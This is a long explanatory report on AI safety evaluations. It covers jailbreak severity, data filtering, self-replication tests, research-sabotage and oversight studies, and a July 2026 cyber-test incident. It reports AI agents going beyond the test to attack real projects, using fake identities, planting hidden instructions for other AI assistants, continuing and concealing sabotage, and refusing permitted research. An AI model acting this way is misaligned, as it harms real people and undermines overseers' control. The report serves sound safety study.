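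Working this closely with companies may also make it harder for a tester to stay independent, and it depends on the companies continuing to provide access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

A dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards led Anthropic to suspend the model in June 2026. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government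 lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this account is secondhand, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in putting the model back on sale.

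Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. AISI had found such jailbreaks in every system it tested up to late 2025. However, Fable 5 had been on the market for only a few days, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which scores four things:

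- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Developers can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

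The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would now be at level 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide severity rating for jailbreaks. A shared scale could help governments decide when to step in. But the Forum's members would be grading failures in their own products, so the ratings would be more credible if an outside body checked them.

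### Why open-weight models are a separate case

When a developer fixes a weakness in a closed model, the fix applies to every user, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Testing an open-weight model's safeguards also reveals little about what determined attackers could do with it, because they have no reason to leave the safeguards in place.

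Strong safeguards on closed models can still give defenders time to prepare before attackers can cheaply use a dangerous ability. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones suggests that the buffer for hacking lasts only a few months.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material. UK AISI described filtering as more than ten times as effective as defences added after training. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2025) that even after such further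 training, the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

A less encouraging study from October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a team that included AISI staff, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. They then tested how well each model could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch each other.

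Filtering was effective and selective, especially in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. But in the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to fill in missing parts. Most of the loss on this task involved viruses that infect humans but are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern, so the average may overstate the protection against the most dangerous viruses.

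The effect was not durable either, as further training restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could undo the protection in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Ten thousand training steps is many more than it takes to defeat other defences, but it is no longer expensive. Neither figure includes the cost of finding suitable data, and some attackers would lack the skill to do the training.

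Recovery cost more in larger models, so filtering might be a bigger obstacle in much larger ones. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, so the result may not apply to other kinds of model. They also measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from a separate collaboration, also reports that harmful knowledge can persist inside filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control who can get the models, or the data needed to retrain them.

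## Is loss of control close?

AISI studies loss of control separately from misuse, because safeguards against misuse do little about a model that acts against the people running it. Its researchers ask whether models have the abilities needed to escape human control, whether they tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and whether people would notice and stop them.

No published test measures how close loss of control is. The relevant abilities have improved quickly, though the evidence comes from simplified tasks and deliberately vulnerable computers. In tests up to April 2026, AISI did not find any model sabotaging safety research on its own initiative, but some models continued sabotage that testers had started. Oversight mostly works on today's systems, but AISI expects it to weaken unless developers protect it.

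### Three conditions for losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. AISI coordinated the first report in this series, in 2024, and its own research follows much the same argument. Three conditions would have to hold:

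- The system can plan and act by itself for long periods, hide what it is doing, and keep running when people try to stop it.
- It tends to use these abilities against people's wishes, either because someone told it to or because training gave it goals that nobody intended.
- People have given it access to something important, and their oversight fails to catch or contain it.

A model that is harmless in one job can be dangerous in another that gives it more access. A customer service chatbot has few ways to copy itself, whereas an agent with a cloud computing account could start up new computers.

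Evidence against any one condition is reassuring, but the three are not independent. If they were, and each had a one in ten chance of being true, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a more capable model may also be better at hiding a bad tendency and at getting past oversight, so the real chance could be much higher.

The answer also depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, even if they could still switch it off. It also describes a three-grade scale from earlier research. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control does serious harm but people can still end it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to reverse. An agent that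 exceeds its instructions for an hour before someone shuts it down is a deviation, while the warnings about human extinction concern strict loss of control.

People could also lose control gradually by handing more and more decisions to AI systems they no longer understand. The tests described here check whether systems actively work around human control, so they do not cover that possibility.

### Can models copy themselves?

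A model that can copy itself to other computers is harder to switch off, because shutting down one machine leaves the copies on other machines running. AISI's RepliBench splits this ability into four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the parameters that make it work), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. Its 20 tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

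For the Trends Report, AISI followed 11 of these tasks over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies and to keep access to the computers running them.

A model that averages 60% across the stages has much less than a 60% chance of escaping. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages and had to pass them all in a row, it would succeed about 13% of the time. Weak performance on the later stages would lower that figure further, and a real attempt would also have to go unnoticed. AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

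A newer experiment tested the installation stage more directly. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, asked agents to break into vulnerable computers and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier, the best success rate was 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, a single instruction led a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, to spread through a chain of computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

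The 81% figure measures how often Claude succeeded in installing Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, not how often it copied itself. Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test. Qwen models can copy themselves without stealing anything, but they did so less reliably. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger model from the previous Qwen series in 19%.

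Palisade had also planted the security flaws, and the agents were following instructions. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that people may soon be unable to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself across thousands of machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in the same article, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about a model spreading by itself.

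O'Reilly's objection is hard to dismiss, because the simulated networks in AISI's published cyber tests have no defenders either. The experiment weakens one reason for reassurance from 2025, because models no longer consistently fail to install copies. But it provides little evidence about whether the copies would survive once people started looking for them.

Escaping control would also take sustained work. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement quickly became dated. AISI had already found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. By July 2026, several models had completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack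 that would take an expert about 20 hours. But that is still far from operating for weeks while people try to find and shut down the model.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

A model could have all these abilities and never use them against anyone. To study how models tend to behave, UK AISI has focused on those that help companies with safety research. It explained in November 2025 that such a model could weaken safeguards, put subtle bugs in monitoring tools or corrupt the training data of later models. The damage might be hard to notice and could make the next generation of models less safe.

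Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside an imaginary AI company, and a second AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant's job was always to change, improve or monitor an AI model, and it could do the job badly on purpose. The researchers varied four features of the task:

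- the aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitoring system
- whether the assistant itself was the model that the research would change
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs, but the researchers read a sample of those and judged them all to be false alarms. In most of the sample, the assistant had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it.

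Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research on self-preservation or whistleblowing. If they had been protecting themselves, they would probably have refused more often when the research was going to change them, but the overall refusal rate was the same when it was not. In some refusals, however, they objected to a model taking part in its own training. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also once declined to help AISI's researchers format text for the study, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception.

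Open refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage because the researchers know about it, though it could still slow safety work. When AISI repeated the exercise with a larger set of tests in April 2026, open refusal had nearly disappeared in the two newest models.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Anthropic models (Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) using 297 scenarios. Again, none of them sabotaged the research unprompted. This is good evidence against frequent sabotage, but not against rare sabotage. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, 297 trials without sabotage would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day could see many cases at that rate.

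AISI added a "continuation" test. Testers used another model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then gave it to the tested model as if it were the model's own earlier work. The model could report the problem and correct it, or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. AISI compared each model's written reasoning with what it told the user about its work. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. The 65% covers only the runs in which sabotage continued, and this kind of concealment occurred in fewer than 5% of all runs.

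The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls these results "a troubling pattern". A less troubling explanation for the continuation is that language models tend to carry on in the manner of the text they have just read. That does not explain why Mythos Preview concealed the sabotage so much more often than the others, and AISI does not know the cause. The situation is artificial, but it could arise when one model takes over work that another has started. The zero for Opus 4.7 suggests that a strong model need not behave this way.

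The tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very unlikely to be caught, and all the tested models could tell the scenarios from ordinary use when AISI asked them to. A clean result on research sabotage also does not establish that models will behave well at other work. In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

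AISI has also looked for models deliberately underperforming in tests, which could hide dangerous abilities. Models can do this when told to. For the Trends Report, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming without being told to. The monitor could detect only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### What makes models disobey?

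Isolated examples of bad behaviour are hard to interpret. Researchers often find them by adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves. A model may also delete an important file because its instructions conflict, not because it has a goal of its own. Critics have called much of the earlier research anecdotal and poorly controlled.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tried to answer this criticism with a much larger experiment, which ran 23 models through 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 results. In one scenario, an AI assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers counted suppressing that message as "unsanctioned behaviour", a term for actions that break norms or go against human intentions, whatever the cause.

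The researchers randomly changed 12 features of the scenarios. They called six strategic, because those should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included whether the model's goal conflicted with people's goals, whether someone planned to replace the model, and whether a human would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of.

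They then estimated how each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds for a given model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Because the effects add inside the exponential, each feature multiplies the odds. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would raise a 10% rate of misbehavior to about 14%.

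To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much better each group predicted behaviour than a model with no features at all:

strategic share = (S + T − N) / 2T

S is the improvement from the strategic features alone, N is the improvement from the other features alone, and T is the improvement from all 12 together. The formula averages S and T − N, which is the improvement from adding the strategic features to the others. If S were 60, N were 50 and T were 100, the strategic share would be 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half.

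That number depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, so the individual effects are more informative. Telling a model not to act against people's wishes had one of the largest effects, which is encouraging. More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's goals, though this varied a lot between models. Strategic features as a group did not become more important as models became more capable.

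Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had little effect on these models' behavior. This counts against the idea that they were scheming effectively, because an agent with a plan should care about that. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They add that their scenarios made this factor less obvious than threats or conflicts, so the models may have missed it.

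UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, goes further than the paper it summarises by treating the results as support for the view that earlier examples partly reflected "genuine misalignment". In the paper, Järviniemi and colleagues avoid calling the behaviour they measured "misaligned" and write that their work gives no direct evidence on the deeper questions. The paper's caution fits the data better. In one scenario where conflict had an especially large effect, recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had asked for, often because they had stopped to ask for clarification.

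The experiment also does not estimate how often models disobey in ordinary use. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of the scenarios, and had to change the scenarios to produce enough of it to study.

### Can people still oversee AI systems?

If a model acted against its operators, they would have to find out in time. Oversight includes testing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how well these methods work and how long they are likely to keep working. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

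UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. Overseers can examine a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. But these methods depend on features of today's models that future systems may not have, such as reasoning mostly in text that people can read and having only a limited ability to game tests.

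*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some are already visible, such as models recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Others depend on design choices that developers may never make, such as building a model that reasons entirely in its internal state instead of in text. This would remove the written reasoning that the paper treats as the most informative source for monitoring.

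AISI's own sabotage tests depend heavily on access to the model's reasoning. Testers could measure Mythos Preview's concealment only because they could read its reasoning and compare it with what it told the user. AISI did not have access to GPT-5's full reasoning, so the researchers could conclude little from the model never mentioning that it might be in a test.

Monitoring actions alone gives some protection, especially when a harmful action is obvious, but Taylor and colleagues do not think it is enough. Methods that examine a model's internal activity are promising, but most are not ready to replace other oversight methods. They expect oversight to deteriorate without intervention, and warn that some of this decline could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on.

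The experts disagreed about several points that affect how worrying this is, including whether models that reason internally will replace today's models and whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about how much tests that tempt a model to misbehave, such as AISI's sabotage scenarios, reveal about real behaviour. If they reveal little, the absence of sabotage in them is less reassuring.

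The forecast is based on expert judgement, and the study does not measure how fast oversight is declining. Its likelihood ratings cover the period before AI can fully automate AI research, with no calendar dates attached. In a personal comment, lead author Jordan Taylor called present oversight "pretty decent" and "Not great, not terrible".

Meanwhile, people are giving agents more freedom to act. For the Trends Report, AISI studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents carry out transactions rather than only read and analyse data. The study relied on public listings and did not check whether the tools worked as advertised, but it suggests that agents' access is growing while they are becoming harder to oversee.

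### What officials and experts have said about timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made the most direct official statement in February 2026, when it said that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". It described early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow a system to escape control. The statement is fairly old, predating Mythos Preview and the Palisade experiment, and it applies only to the systems of the time. The report calls the timing of the risk uncertain and records wide disagreement among experts.

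AISI has given no date for loss of control. In its December 2025 Trends Report, it wrote that unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", and that many experts take this possibility seriously. It also thought that progress in the coming years might plausibly lead to AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but it warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

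The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has sounded more urgent. On 30 November 2026, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Self-improvement could make loss of control more likely by speeding up progress, but the two are different, because people might still be able to monitor a self-improving system and shut it down.

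Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has gone further, saying that superintelligent AI could come within 12 months. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He does not claim the number is precise, and he thinks experts will not settle their basic disagreements until it is too late to change course. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving argues that such a system would need only four kinds of skill: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. He wants developers to pause now.

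Irving's old job gives his opinion weight, and he may know of results that AISI has not published, but he was speaking for himself. He gave 12 months as when superintelligent AI might arrive. His 50% estimate is for the chance of extinction and has no date, so the two figures do not imply a 50% chance of disaster within a year.

Other prominent researchers have given short timelines. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave a series of public lectures with Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summed up their message as a "three-year alarm bell on AI outsmarting human control", which is a headline writer's phrase and doesn't include a probability.

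Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reject the danger because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities. Others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. The rapid gains in hacking and self-replication make it harder to be confident that the abilities will never arrive. The monitoring argument is stronger for now, since AISI agrees that oversight largely works, but it holds only if monitoring keeps up as models improve.

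### What would show that loss of control was close?

The published results cannot settle the dispute over timing, because nobody knows what scores would mean that control was about to fail. A straight line through RepliBench's results for early 2023 and summer 2025 would reach 100% in 2027, but a perfect score would mean only that models could do simplified versions of 11 separate tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have not agreed on dangerous thresholds, and that abilities may combine in ways researchers do not yet understand.

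A convincing case that loss of control was close would need evidence of several kinds:

- A model can complete the whole sequence, from obtaining its own weights to keeping copies alive, against defenders who are trying to stop it.
- It sometimes tries to do so without instructions, in conditions it has no reason to think are a test, and often enough to matter across all its users.
- The monitoring that companies actually use would miss the attempt or react too late.
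- Once the model had escaped, people could not shut down the copies or cut off their computing power at an acceptable cost.

A forecast would also need an estimate of how quickly each of these is changing. Evidence that a model fails at one of them is reassuring about that model, but not necessarily about its successor.

Current research falls well short of this standard. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

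The six researchers rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is low. They rated self-replication "speculative" because the two studies available to them gave conflicting evidence. Three of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so a wish to downplay the danger probably doesn't explain their cautious verdict. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and several of the properties it assessed have been getting stronger.

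Better tests may not fully close the gap. The most realistic test of whether a model would escape is to give it a real chance, which no responsible researcher could do with a dangerous model. Uuk and colleagues therefore argue for more realistic simulations, along with monitoring and incident reports once models are in use. Incidents can reveal behaviour that a simulation misses, but people might not detect the most severe ones, or might detect them too late to recover.

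## What happened when AI agents left the bounds of a UK test in July 2026?

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

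A mistaken belief that the targets were fictional does not seem to explain the attack. When AISI replayed the case in a simulation, Mythos 5 carried on just as often after learning that the target was a real person. But AISI had set up the conditions that made the attack possible, and those conditions were unlike ordinary use.

### From the test to the public report

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total, each time asking the agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the agents worked inside virtual machines that kept them apart from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.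 Open internet access and disabled classifiers were both standard in its cyber tests at the time, because AISI wanted to measure the most that a model could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so there were fewer than 19 separate attacks.

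That agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then turned to a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It chose a project on GitHub, a code-sharing website, without properly checking whether the project was connected to the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When a reviewer objected, the agent passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried again. It also planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants.

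In a separate run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts the earlier agent had left behind. The runs were not fully independent, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way by itself.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models and, over the following days, searched the records of all 122 runs.

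Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. The maintainer had refused the code. A member of the public had suspected that the code was malicious and opened some of it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several of the attempts had nearly succeeded, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if people had not been alert.

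In August, AISI wrote that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm, but by October AISI (2026) was saying there had been none. The August wording is safer, because investigators may not be able to trace everyone who came across the agents' files and messages.

### Four possible explanations

Mythos 5 may have thought that the people it was attacking were characters in the exercise. It called them "personas", and hacking exercises often contain staged material. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario.

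AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, which may also have contributed. It had not been sure that models needed such instructions if their developers had already trained them to behave as intended. A human security tester who got stuck would normally know not to target strangers.

In some runs, the test instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had no legitimate way to finish. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten runs with this error. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some of the unsanctioned behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

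The fourth explanation is misalignment, meaning the model did not act as its developers and users intended. On this account, Mythos 5 prioritized finishing the task over avoiding harm to people. All four could be partly true, so AISI needed to find out how much each contributed.

### What happened when AISI replayed the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all from AISI, replayed the most serious run with different information. A long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the software around an agent periodically condenses the record into a summary that the agent continues from. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed words such as "persona" that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating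 that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, while another AI model simulated the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task, to compare its answers with its behaviour.

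They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added information to all 16 pieces. Once the summary contained about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 pieces it continued the attack in every run.

A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of what happened in July. A misunderstanding about who was real can't easily explain those three runs, though the order appeared in the summary, where a model may give it less weight than an instruction from the user.

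Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were also weak. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many human developers use such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the person blocking the only route it had found must be part of the exercise. That assumes the route was the intended one.

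The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to check.

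The replay is good evidence that a mistaken belief was not keeping the attack going, but weaker evidence about why the attack began, because the summary already contained Mythos 5's plan. Asking a model about harm may also prompt it to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs in which it kept attacking included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

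Five other models that took over from the same summary also frequently continued the attack in conditions where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did not continue it. The size of the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the rest.

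### Would other models start such an attack?

AISI had already built a separate test of whether models would start an attack like this on their own. It ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published the results on 28 September. The test was fully simulated and ran with the cyber classifiers off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

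*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Each scenario gave the model a difficult hacking challenge, a list of networks it was allowed to attack, and a record of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and the suggested next steps did not mention a supply-chain attack.

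They then took the ten scenarios that had most often produced this behaviour and added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With that line added, GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. A clear instruction had also removed most, but not all, of the problem in the replay of the July attack.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was automated. Souly and colleagues point out that such automatic replies are common in agent tests, including AISI's. Evaluators who use them may therefore seem to approve an action they would have forbidden.

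In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
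| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, so the July incident was not unique to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test ended.

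AISI had asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models would attack strangers in real hacking tests, let alone in other work. GPT-6 Astra's results are especially hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. A model may behave with less restraint after inferring that nobody can get hurt. AISI still found the behaviour concerning because the attacks went beyond what the instructions allowed, even in a simulation.

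The low rates for the newer Claude models may instead be underestimates. Those models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's first public response dealt mainly with testing. The company called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (4 August 2026).

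Anthropic's later findings were more critical of the model. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside AISI's analysis, confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that the company considered the case about as serious as one in its own testing, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index.

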